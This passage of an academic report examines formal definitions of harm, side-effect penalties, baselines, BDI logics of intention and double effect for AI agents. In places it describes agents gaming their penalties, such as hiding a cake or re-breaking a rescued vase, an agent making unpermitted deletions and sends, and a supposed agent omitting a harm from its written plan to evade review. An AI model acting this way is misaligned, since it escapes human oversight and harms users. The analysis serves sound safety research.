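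Richens and colleagues hold Eve's inaction fixed for the theft but not for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. Their judgement of whether she harmed Bob therefore already relies on a judgement about her intention. They reply that these are two kinds of harm and that each question has its own answer. This seems right, but a program that has to decide whether to fire still needs a rule for which answer to use.

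### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues attach the default to the victim's welfare instead. Their model gives every outcome a utility and also has a default utility, *d*. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual outcome has a utility below *d*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

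The event *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third condition, that the alternative would have led to an outcome no worse than the actual one. This condition is needed because the second uses "caused" in Halpern's sense, which allows other variables to be held at their actual values. The actual outcome can therefore be compared with one that the alternative would not have produced.

In their main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The manufacturer has given the system two options, to do nothing or to steer into the safety fence. The system steers into the fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. Being uninjured is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence 0.5, and hitting the stationary car 0.

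If the default utility is 1, Bob's outcome, worth 0.5, meets the first condition. For the second, we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, and suppose that it did not steer into the fence. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused a worse outcome and harmed him. But if we don't hold that fact fixed, not steering into the fence would have meant hitting the stationary car, which is worse, so the system did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can therefore say that its policy was justified even though it harmed Bob.

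Bob replies that the car should have warned him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle in time. If we add a warning to the car's options and accept that Bob could have swerved in time, the car did strictly harm him. With Richens and colleagues' formula, the harm is 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if the default is to warn Bob. Under both definitions, the dispute becomes a disagreement about which options the car should have had.

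Beckers and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing the default utility. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They also think that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by performing euthanasia may be using different defaults.

### Where the two definitions disagree

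Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but owes him nothing. She keeps them, and Bob is no worse off than before. Both definitions imply that she did not harm him, because keeping the clubs is the default action and Bob's utility without them is the default utility. Now suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a club. Alice knows nothing about this and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him.

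For Richens and colleagues, keeping the clubs is still the default, so Alice's harm is still 0 and she merely failed to benefit Bob. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Bob's utility when he has no clubs and is not robbed. Bob's outcome is worse than that, and he would have avoided it if Alice had given him the clubs, so she harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider this verdict a mistake. Beckers and colleagues defend it, arguing that causing harm is morally neutral. A forest fire can harm people, and saying that Alice harmed Bob does not mean that she is to blame.

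In this report's terms, Alice allowed the robbery, so Beckers and colleagues use "harm" to cover allowing as well as doing. If the default in the drowning case is that the stranger stays alive, both bystanders harm the stranger. Only a default action can distinguish the bystanders, and only if that action is staying on the bank.

The two groups also disagree about the medical example. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. They take the cured state as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with treatment 2, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so it harms 20%, even though half of those patients would have died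 of the disease anyway.

They object that if giving no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, but Richens and colleagues' agent also counts the utility of survival. Treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent would choose treating nobody over treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. Richens and colleagues defend their figures by pointing to ordinary medical usage, in which a drug that works less well than another is called less effective, not harmful.

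### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, needed a baseline for a different reason. Someone who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its way. Instead of listing everything that matters, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the world gets further from a baseline state.

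Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. Let reach(*s*, *z*) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent could get from state *s* to state *z*. If *s*′ is the baseline state and there are *N* states, the penalty for being in *s* is

(1/*N*) Σ max{0, reach(*s*′, *z*) − reach(*s*, *z*)}

where the sum runs over all states *z*. This counts only lost options. Breaking the vase is costly because the agent can no longer reach any state with an unbroken vase.

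Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of extra goals instead. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty for action *a* is Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|, summed over the goals. Because of the absolute value, the penalty discourages the agent from gaining abilities as well as losing them.

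The baseline can be the agent's starting state. It can also be inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. Or it can be stepwise inaction, the state that would follow if the agent, given its actual past, did nothing at this one step. Turner's formula uses stepwise inaction.

Three small invented gridworlds show how each baseline fails. In each, the agent earns 10 points for its task, loses 1 point for each move, and loses 5 points if an object is intact in one of the two compared states and destroyed in the other. The comparison happens after every move with stepwise inaction, and once, at the end, with the other two baselines.

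- *Preventing natural change.* The agent has to walk four cells along a corridor. It passes a cake, which its owner will eat before the end. Hiding the cake takes two extra moves.
- *Undoing one's own good effects.* A conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards a drop, and the agent's task is to lift the vase off the belt. This takes one move. The agent can use a second move to put the vase back, and it will then fall and break.
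- *Missing delayed harm.* The agent has to cross a room, which takes four moves. The direct route goes over a pressure plate that starts a conveyor belt, and a few steps later a vase falls off the end. Going round the plate takes six moves.

The table gives the agent's total score for each choice. The agent makes the choice with the higher score.

| Choice | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
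|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cake | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Hide the cake | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Leave the rescued vase safe | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Put the vase back on the belt | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Go round the plate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Step on the plate | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent hides the cake from its owner, because the owner eating it would change that state. If the baseline is inaction, the agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back where it will break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A penalty that counts only losses would remove the incentive to put the vase back, but it would also let the agent smash the rescued vase without being penalized.

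With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent steps on the plate. The vase is still intact at that step whether or not the agent moves. By the time the vase falls, it would fall whatever the agent did, so the damage never shows up as a difference between acting and doing nothing.

A designer can fix this by having the program compare two forecasts after each move, one in which the agent does nothing more and one in which it also skipped that move. Stepping on the plate now brings an immediate 5-point penalty, so the agent goes round. But suppose the agent has already stepped on the plate and could press a switch to stop the belt. Pressing it changes the forecast from a broken vase to an intact one, so the agent is penalized another 5 points for preventing the damage it set in motion. If the penalty counts only losses, pressing the switch uses up only a move, but the agent still gains nothing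 by it.

Later work has moved towards marking particular actions as dangerous. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, mention agents that learn which actions are reversible from the order of events, and guards that block language-model agents from actions that are hard to reverse. In their simulated office, they label each of the agent's tools by whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes one that nobody can undo. The agent must propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to agree before taking it. Sending an email counts as irreversible because other people will have read it, even though the only change to the mailbox is an added message.

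A program checks these rules by replaying the agent's actions. It found 94 deletions and sends that the untrained model made without permission on one set of test tasks. Training helped, but the habit of asking for permission carried over only partly to tools the model had not seen.

This method needs no baseline state, because whoever labels the tools decides in advance which changes matter, and the user's consent replaces the penalty. But an agent that takes no actions passes every check, whatever happens as a result. An action like stepping on the plate would also pass if its developer had labelled it as correctable.

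### A moving car and a standing duty

A moving car has no obvious way of doing nothing. If "nothing" means leaving the steering wheel and pedals as they are, the car will crash on a bend. A stepwise penalty that counts every difference from that baseline would penalize ordinary steering. One that counts only losses would not penalize the car for scraping a cyclist, because a crash would have been worse. Using the starting state as the baseline does not help either, since a car is supposed to end up somewhere else.

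Beckers and colleagues describe a fallback that manufacturers already use, in which a car that alerts its driver and gets no response within 10 seconds flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. This could serve as a default action, but it is a manoeuvre that engineers chose because it is usually safe. It is also not available to a car that will crash in 8 seconds, before the 10-second wait ends.

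An agent with a job to do raises a similar problem. In one of Richens and colleagues' variations on the medical example, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The default is now treatment 1. The patient was evidently not robust, so treatment 1 would have saved him unless he was resistant, and the harm is 0.6. In another variation, a bystander with no duty to the patient does not treat him, and he dies. The default is now no treatment, so the harm is 0, even though this patient has the same disease and the same chances as the first and also gets no treatment.

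The same would apply to monitoring software that should sound an alarm when a patient stops breathing. If the baseline is a silent monitor, the software does no harm by staying silent. Its silence counts as harm only if the baseline is a monitor that works.

### Letting oneself do harm

Suppose an agent put poison in a teapot this morning, and someone will drink from it this afternoon unless the agent warns him. Failing to warn him does not seem to be a second killing, but it seems different from failing to warn someone whose tea a stranger poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Persson and Hanna have used cases like this to challenge the doctrine of doing and allowing, which does not specify how to treat people who allow themselves to have done harm.

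Hanna holds that if the agent can either warn the one person about to drink the tea or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn the drinker. Normally she ought to save five people rather than one, so failing to warn him is worse than merely allowing his death. Hanna also holds that if five people are about to drink the tea, and the agent can reach them only by driving along a narrow mountain path and over an unconscious man, she must not drive over him. If she had to choose between killing one and killing five, she ought to kill the one, so failing to warn the five is not as bad as killing them.

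A program must specify when "doing nothing" starts. The baseline could be a world in which the agent did nothing from a point before she poisoned the tea, or one in which she does nothing from now on. The table shows how many deaths are attributed to her under each baseline.

| Choice | Inaction since this morning | Inaction from now on | Hanna's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the one drinker | 0 | 0 | Required |
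| Save the five swimmers instead | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Drive over the man to warn five drinkers | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| Stay where she is | 5 | 0 | Required |

The morning baseline matches Hanna's verdict about the swimmers, but it implies that the agent should drive over the man. The baseline that starts now protects the man on the path, but it treats the drinker like any other stranger, so the agent should save the five swimmers instead. A program could combine the baselines by weighting the deaths differently. Let each stranger whom the agent allows to die count as 1, each drinker she fails to warn as *w*, and each person she kills now as *k*. The verdict about the swimmers requires *w* to be more than 5, and the verdict about the path requires *k* to be more than 5*w*. If the weights are added together, anyone who accepts both verdicts must think that killing one person is worse than letting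 25 strangers die.

Persson doubts that either baseline has a good justification. He finds it mysterious that what we are doing now should have special importance. He also thinks it self-indulgent to care more about the rights we violate ourselves than about equally serious violations by others. In another of his cases, an agent has her finger on a trigger and feels a spasm coming that will fire the gun and kill someone unless she suppresses it. Persson argues that it cannot matter morally whether the spasm comes from inside or outside the agent. With a robot, even that might be unclear, because a faulty motor could count as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.

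Charlotte Unruh argues that such cases, though they may look contrived, belong to a larger group in which an agent is connected to a harm in more than one way. One example is deciding whether to limit the climate damage from our own past emissions. Long-running software agents will face simple versions of the problem. For example, an agent might schedule a deletion and learn the next day that someone needs the files. A baseline that starts on the second day does not treat the deletion as the agent's doing.

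### Whether a baseline can be neutral

Frances Kamm thinks that, except in cases with several sufficient causes, the right baseline for doing and allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Colombo's reply that Kamm can be confident of this only after accepting a particular account of the distinction. The moving car and poisoned tea cases support Colombo's reply, because people can agree on all the facts of either case and still disagree about what would count as not intervening.

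The cases of the doctor and the bystander have the same equations, options and utilities, and end in the same death. Any rule that picks the baseline from those facts alone must pick the same one for both, so it assigns both a harm of 0 or both a harm of 0.6. To distinguish the cases, the rule must also take into account the doctor's duty to treat the patient.

Someone can refuse to separate them. Beckers and colleagues come close when they say that causing harm is morally neutral and leave blame to another theory. But their default utilities also depend on what people are entitled to expect. They say Batman does not harm Robin by keeping a set of golf clubs for himself, but probably does if Robin has been his caddy for years and has received new clubs every season.

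Richens and colleagues say that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. They let the user choose it separately for each question. But they explain that Alice keeping her clubs is the default because she has no ethical obligation to give them away. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over. Beckers and colleagues object that a default is of little use if any action can serve as one, and that the definition does not determine which actions qualify.

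So a baseline can be neutral, but then it will not match ordinary judgements about who did harm and who allowed it. A baseline that does match them has to include some of the agent's duties, so it is circular in the same way as default values that depend on duties. Clinical guidelines, like the gardener's contract, avoid the circle because someone wrote them down in advance. A hospital could take its guidelines as the default and measure the harm doctors cause by departing from them, but it could not use that default to find out whether the guidelines themselves do harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard, very reliable drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction to it. If prescribing that drug is the default, the measured harm is 0.

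## Belief-desire-intention logics and the problem of side effects

Two agents can do the same harm, measured against the same baseline, and differ only in whether they intend it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics represent that difference with separate operators for what an agent believes, wants and intends. Computer scientists developed these logics from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, and soon found it hard to keep foreseen side effects from counting as intended.

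### Intention as commitment

Many philosophers had tried to explain an intention as a combination of desires and beliefs. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) treated it as a separate state of mind, because people settle on plans in advance and use them to coordinate what they do later. You can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that you can't do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because your intentions should fit together into one plan that you could complete if your beliefs are true.

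On Bratman's account, intentions play three roles. They give an agent problems to solve, since someone who intends to give a lecture in Amsterdam has to work out how to get there. They rule out conflicting options, so once she intends to drive, she has no reason to look up train times. They also lead her to track whether she is succeeding and, normally, to try again if an attempt fails.

Bratman used these roles to separate intended effects from foreseen ones. The Information Philosopher's web page *Double Effect* traces his example to earlier cases by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. In the example, two bombers want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door. Both raids would weaken the enemy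 equally.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in class. He has to reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, such as moving troops nearby. If his bombs miss the school, he has a reason to go back. Strategic Bomber is just as certain that the children will die, but he does not need to find out when they are in class, he can move the troops, and he has no reason to return if the plant is destroyed and the children survive. So he foresees the deaths without intending them. Likewise, Foot's tram driver would not climb down and finish off the workman with a crowbar if the workman survived. Some philosophers argue that even Terror Bomber needs the enemy only to believe that the children are dead.

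Bratman also distinguished intending to do something from doing it intentionally. In his example, an ambidextrous player tries to hit a target in each of two difficult video games at once, knowing that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits one, and it seems that he did so intentionally. But if he intended to hit that target, he must also have intended to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard at both. It is irrational to intend two things you know you can't both do, so Bratman concluded that the player hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it. The doctrine of double effect concerns what an agent intends, and this distinction allows someone to say that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, and hold him responsible, without saying that he intends their deaths.

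### How the pain gets in

The standard example of the side-effect problem is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. She does not intend the pain, so a logic of intention should not imply that she does.

BDI logics usually describe states of mind with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be or turn out. An agent believes something if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. The simplest treatment of intention copies this. The agent chooses some worlds, and intends whatever is true in all of them. The pain then follows in a few steps:

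1. The patient intends the filling, so the dentist fills her tooth in every world she has chosen.
2. She believes that fillings always hurt, so they hurt in every world she considers possible.
3. She chooses only from the worlds she considers possible.
4. Therefore the filling hurts in every world she has chosen, and she intends the pain.

By the same reasoning, Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children. The patient also intends everything she considers inevitable, including tomorrow's sunrise.

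Step 3 is a condition called realism. Without a condition like this, the patient could choose a painless filling that she considers impossible and then plan her day around it.

### Persistent goals

The most influential early BDI logic came from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, kept realism but required more of an intention than choice. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give a slightly simplified version. PREF(φ) means that φ is true in all the chosen worlds, Fφ that φ will be true at some time, Gφ that φ will always be true, and U is "until":

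- Achievement goal: AGOAL(φ) = PREF(Fφ) ∧ BEL(¬φ)
- Persistent goal: PGOAL(φ) = AGOAL(φ) ∧ [AGOAL(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(G¬φ))]
- Intention: INTEND(φ) = PGOAL(φ) ∧ BEL(the agent will do something that makes φ true)

In words, the agent has chosen that φ will come true and believes that it has not done so yet. It will keep this goal until it believes that φ has come true or never will. And it believes that it will bring φ about by its own action. (The original definition also lets the agent drop a goal for some other reason. For example, a student who is locked out may plan to climb the wall, then give up the idea when someone opens the door.)

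The patient still chooses the pain, because the derivation above gives PREF(F pain). But suppose she reads in the waiting room about a new anaesthetic and begins to think the filling might not hurt. Some of her chosen worlds are now painless, so she no longer has pain as a goal, even though she does not believe that the pain has come or that it never will. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and she did not intend it. She still has the goal of having the tooth filled.

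This only works if she stops believing that the pain will occur. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, objected that it does not protect an agent who always believes that the side effect will occur. If the patient is certain of the pain until the drilling starts, the pain meets the conditions for a persistent goal. She avoids this only if the tooth already hurts, because she then can't believe that the pain has yet to come, but that is irrelevant to whether she intends it. The "until" clause also makes her intentions depend on the future, so whether she intends the pain on Monday can depend on what she reads in the waiting room on Friday.

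The definition implies that the passer-by at the switch intends the workman's death if he is certain throughout that the workman will die, but not if he wonders for a moment whether the workman will jump clear. A program that used this definition to apply double effect would probably treat an agent with accurate forecasts more harshly than one with vague forecasts, even if they had the same plan.

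The theory does better on a case by Roderick Chisholm, in which a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. The thought of the murder upsets him so much that he accidentally hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Cohen and Levesque's full definition of intention requires the agent to bring about the result through an action he expected to have that result, so the accident does not fulfil the nephew's intention.

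Munindar Singh found several logical faults in Cohen and Levesque's theory. One is that an agent can't intentionally ring an alarm twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, and the agent has just rung the alarm. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, repair this by attaching an expected outcome to each action. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot then, who may not be the people who heard the first. The three conclude that agents should intend actions only for the sake of what the actions bring about. But they keep Cohen and Levesque's treatment of side effects, which they admit gives the right answer "for the wrong reasons".

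### Separate worlds for belief, desire and intention

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff made intention a basic attitude instead of defining it in terms of choice and belief. Their agent has three sets of worlds, one for its beliefs, one for its goals (the desires it has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent) and one for its intentions. Each world is a tree of possible futures, so it can represent both the agent's options and what will happen.

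Rao and Georgeff replaced realism with a condition they call strong realism, which runs in the other direction. (Meyer and colleagues also use that name for Cohen and Levesque's condition.) Every belief world must have a goal world that is a pruned copy of it, with the same facts but possibly fewer branches, and every goal world must have an intention world that is a pruned copy of it. Strong realism ensures that the agent believes its goals are achievable, but it does not require every goal world to come from a belief world.

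The patient's state of mind could then look like this:

| World | What happens in it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Belief world | She either goes to the dentist, with a filling and pain, or stays at home with neither | What she considers possible |
| Goal world 1 | She goes to the dentist, with a filling and pain | Pruned copy of the belief world |
| Goal world 2 | She goes to the dentist, with a filling and no pain | No belief world |
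| Intention worlds 1 and 2 | The same as goal worlds 1 and 2 | Copies of the goal worlds |

She intends the filling because it occurs in both intention worlds, but she does not intend the pain, which occurs in only one. Rao and Georgeff prove that such a model is possible no matter how firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use this belief in her planning, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller. On Bratman's account, if she intended the pain, she would have to rule out the painkiller because it conflicts with that intention.

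Because intention is a basic attitude in this logic, different kinds of commitment can be described separately. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent also drops it if it no longer has the goal. A blindly committed Terror Bomber whose first raid missed the school would return, but an open-minded one might not if the war had changed his goals.

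A drawback of this solution is that it relies on goal world 2, which the patient considers impossible and which is included only to stop the pain from being true in every goal world. In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) compared the two approaches using Bratman's principle that it is irrational to intend something you believe you won't do, but not irrational to intend something without believing that you will do it. They found that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of this principle faithfully but does not solve all the side-effect problems, while their own solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the principle. They then proposed conditions that combine the ideas behind the two logics.

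### Intending whatever follows logically

Rao and Georgeff's logic stops beliefs from turning into intentions, but intentions still generate other intentions. Their operator obeys the rule

INTEND(φ) ∧ INTEND(φ → ψ) → INTEND(ψ)

and the agent intends every logical truth, including that one plus one is two. This follows from treating an intention as whatever is true in all the intention worlds, whichever worlds those are. The patient therefore intends that either the dentist fills her tooth or the surgery burns down, because this is true whenever the dentist fills her tooth.

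These examples are odd but harmless. The rule matters more when the modeller has to decide what counts as a logical consequence. Foot's trapped explorers say they only want to blow the man blocking the exit into small pieces. If the model treats being dead as part of what it means to be in small pieces, he is dead in every intention world, so they intend his death. If the model treats it as something the explorers merely believe, it can include an intention world where he is in pieces but alive, and then they don't intend his death. The logic does not determine which model is right.

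Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, argued that normal modal logics, whose operators all mean truth throughout some set of worlds, are wrong for intention. They proposed a model whose elements represent the agent's state of mind more directly, and argued that it is much simpler and captures properties of intention that earlier work had missed. Chen and Liu (1999), in *A Logic of Intention*, also gave up the standard semantics. Their logic forbids all side-effect inferences except one class, and a program can always work out which consequences an intention has.

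Another approach keeps the worlds but gives the agent a separate set of them for each thing it prefers. The patient's preferences then include the set of all worlds where she has a filling, but need not include the set where she is in pain, even if she believes that fillings always cause pain. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic of this kind by Su and others, which blocks the dentist inference and still prevents an agent from intending what it believes to be false. The drawback is that preferring "φ and ψ" no longer implies preferring φ.

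Losing that rule could matter for a test of double effect. If a program describes Terror Bomber's aim as the single item "the children die and the enemy surrenders", we cannot infer without the rule that he aims at the children's deaths. A planner could then pass the test by combining each harm with the benefit it serves into a single aim.

### Blocking the means along with the side effects

A logic of intention should treat some consequences of what an agent intends as intended too. Someone who intends an end and believes a certain means is necessary should come to intend the means or give up the end. The first role Bratman gives intention depends on this, because an intention poses a problem that the agent solves by settling on means.

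Suppose the patient believes that a filling always involves drilling and always hurts. The drilling is a means, since it removes the decay, and the pain is a side effect. The table shows whether each logic requires her to intend them. The first and third rows instead show whether she must choose them, since those conditions apply to choice. The third condition is a weaker form of realism proposed by David Sadek.

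| Account | Drilling | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Every chosen world is one that she considers possible | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but intentions must be persistent goals | Only if her belief never wavers | Only if her belief never wavers |
| At least one chosen world is one that she considers possible | No | No |
| Rao and Georgeff's strong realism | No | No |
| A separate set of worlds for each thing preferred | No | No |

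The two columns are identical because she believes that both drilling and pain accompany every filling. Possible worlds specify what is true, but not what anything is for. So a logic that blocks the inference from intending a filling to intending the pain also blocks the inference from intending an end to intending the necessary means.

For double effect, this failure is more serious than the original problem. Suppose that Terror Bomber intends victory and believes that it requires the children's deaths. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the modeller can add an intention world in which the enemy surrenders and the children live, so that Terror Bomber doesn't intend their deaths. A program that checks only for intended deaths would then let him bomb the school.

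A stronger commitment to means causes the opposite problem. Under a definition by Sadek and Philippe Bretier, one of several that Meyer and colleagues review, an agent that intends a goal wants to do every action it believes would achieve it. Critics pointed out that this would include illegal and very costly actions. If someone intends to go to Paris and there is a train strike, the definition might commit him to stealing a car.

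A program needs a record of which actions and effects serve which goals. It could then infer that an agent who intends the filling also intends the drilling, without inferring that the agent intends the pain. A planning task contains much of this information, because a program can delete an effect and check whether the plan still reaches its goal, as Lindner and colleagues do. But the program then relies on the record instead of the logic to separate intended effects from side effects, and if a modeller leaves a harmful means out of the record, the harm again counts as unintended.

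### Where the intentions come from

BDI logics describe how an agent's intentions should fit with its beliefs and how long they should last, but the modeller has to supply the intentions. Rao and Georgeff say they have not dealt with how an agent forms an intention by deliberating. Their theorem about the patient shows only that she can intend the filling without intending the pain. If the modeller leaves out the painless world, the patient intends the pain, and the logic also allows that model. So an investigator cannot use the logic to determine which of the two bombers flew a given raid.

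This matters less for a program built with explicit goals and plans, because its engineer can read the intentions from the program's data. Even for such programs, Rao and Georgeff (1995) wrote in *BDI Agents* that theories and implementations had developed with little or no connection between them, and set out to join them. A trained neural network usually has no such explicit record of intentions. An agent built on a language model can write out a plan before it acts, which looks like the kind of record that BDI logics need. But if the agent had learned that plans mentioning a harm get rejected, it could leave the harm out of the plan and still act to bring it about.

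Bratman's three roles suggest three things an investigator could check in an agent's behaviour: whether it looked for ways to bring the harm about, whether it rejected options that would have prevented the harm, and whether it tried again when the harm failed to occur. These checks would probably work best for agents that act over many steps, because a single action, such as throwing a switch, leaves little to observe.

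Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention from behaviour without assuming any particular state of mind. His method applies to agents that make decisions under uncertainty, and is meant to help decide who is responsible after an autonomous system causes harm. It uses two numbers. Agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that the agent could give an event by acting differently. The intention quotient is where the event's probability under the agent's actual behaviour falls between those two, on a scale from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. In an invented example, a car could make hitting a pedestrian as likely as 90% or as unlikely as 10%, and its actual driving makes it 30% likely. Its agency is 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.25.

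A low quotient is evidence that the car was not trying to hit the pedestrian. A high one is harder to interpret, because it may not separate an intended death from one that was only foreseen. If the passer-by throws the switch, the workman is certain to die, and if he leaves it alone, the workman is safe. A passer-by who throws the switch therefore has an agency of 1 over the death and an intention quotient of 1. Someone who threw it to murder the workman would get the same two numbers.

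## Intention defined by what the agent would otherwise have chosen

The rescuer and the murderer at the switch have the same intention quotient under Cano Córdoba's method. But if the workman had been going to die anyway, the rescuer would still have thrown the switch to save the five, while the murderer would have left it alone.

Several formal definitions of intention depend on what the agent would otherwise have chosen. Roughly, an agent intends an effect of its action if some other action would serve the agent at least as well, supposing the effect were going to happen anyway. To apply this definition, we need to know the agent's options, what it believes about their results and how much it values each result. We also have to decide which other actions to consider.

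### Deleting effects from the agent's decision

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses the idea to model how people judge trolley cases. It represents each case as an influence diagram, a causal graph with separate nodes for states of the world, the agent's decisions and the agent's utilities. In the switch case, the five survivors are worth 5, the workman's death is worth −1, and throwing the switch has a small negative utility because it departs from the default. A program finds the best policy, which is the best choice at every decision node. The agent's intention is a minimal set of nodes whose deletion would change that policy.

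If we delete the nodes for the workman, the agent still throws the switch, so his death is a side effect. If we delete the nodes for the five, the agent has no reason to accept the small penalty for throwing the switch and leaves it alone, so the agent intended to save them.

A policy can contain several decisions, so the definition also covers plans. In one case, one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and an empty branch leads off the side track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but throwing a second switch diverts it onto the empty branch. The model predicts that someone who throws the first switch also intends to throw the second.

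Observers rarely know what an agent values, so the program starts with probabilities for different values and keeps those that would have led the agent to act as it did. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 100 people with 11 versions of the switch case, which varied the number of strangers on each track and sometimes put the agent's brother on one of them. Participants were most likely to say that the agent threw the switch in order to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model has five free parameters, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers.

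### Intending an action, a variable and an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models and hold variables at chosen values instead of deleting them. They define intention in three steps.

Under the first definition, an agent intends an action it performs if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. Someone having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because they had no alternative. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend it. But the definition also implies that a smoker who lights a cigarette while preferring, on balance, not to smoke does not intend to light it, which seems wrong.

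The second step defines what it means to intend to *affect* some variables, *O*, by doing *a*. There must be a set *O*′ that contains *O* and meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in *O*′ were going to take the values that *a* would give them, whatever the agent did, some alternative *a*′ would be at least as good as *a*. In symbols, EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O*′ held at its values under *a*), where *a*′ ranges over a chosen list of alternatives called the reference set.
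2. No smaller set within *O*′ meets the first condition.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case of Louis to explain the larger set *O*′. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella dies. In another, he gains 50 from each death. Going to jail would cost him 200. If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 in both versions. The table shows what he would get if he didn't plant it.

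| What would happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dies | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, the bomb would be pointless if Rufus were going to die anyway, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Holding both deaths fixed would also make the bomb pointless, but the second condition excludes that set because it is larger than necessary, so Sibella's death remains a side effect. In the second version, holding only one death fixed would not stop Louis. He would seem to intend neither death if we tested them one at a time, so the definition allows each to count as part of a larger set.

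The second condition can also exclude something the agent wants. Suppose studying has a utility of -1 for a student, good grades are worth 10 to her, and the job they will get her is worth another 10. Studying scores 19. If she were going to get good grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would score 20. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with the grades and assigning the first 10 to it. Accomplishment and the job then form a second minimal set, so she intends both, although only the modeller's description of her has changed.

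The third step covers particular outcomes. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, even if that is what happens. So an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable only if it intends to affect that variable, considers the value a possible result of its action, and prefers no other possible result to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" is an odd word for unlikely outcomes, such as winning the lottery, and that "hopes" fits better.

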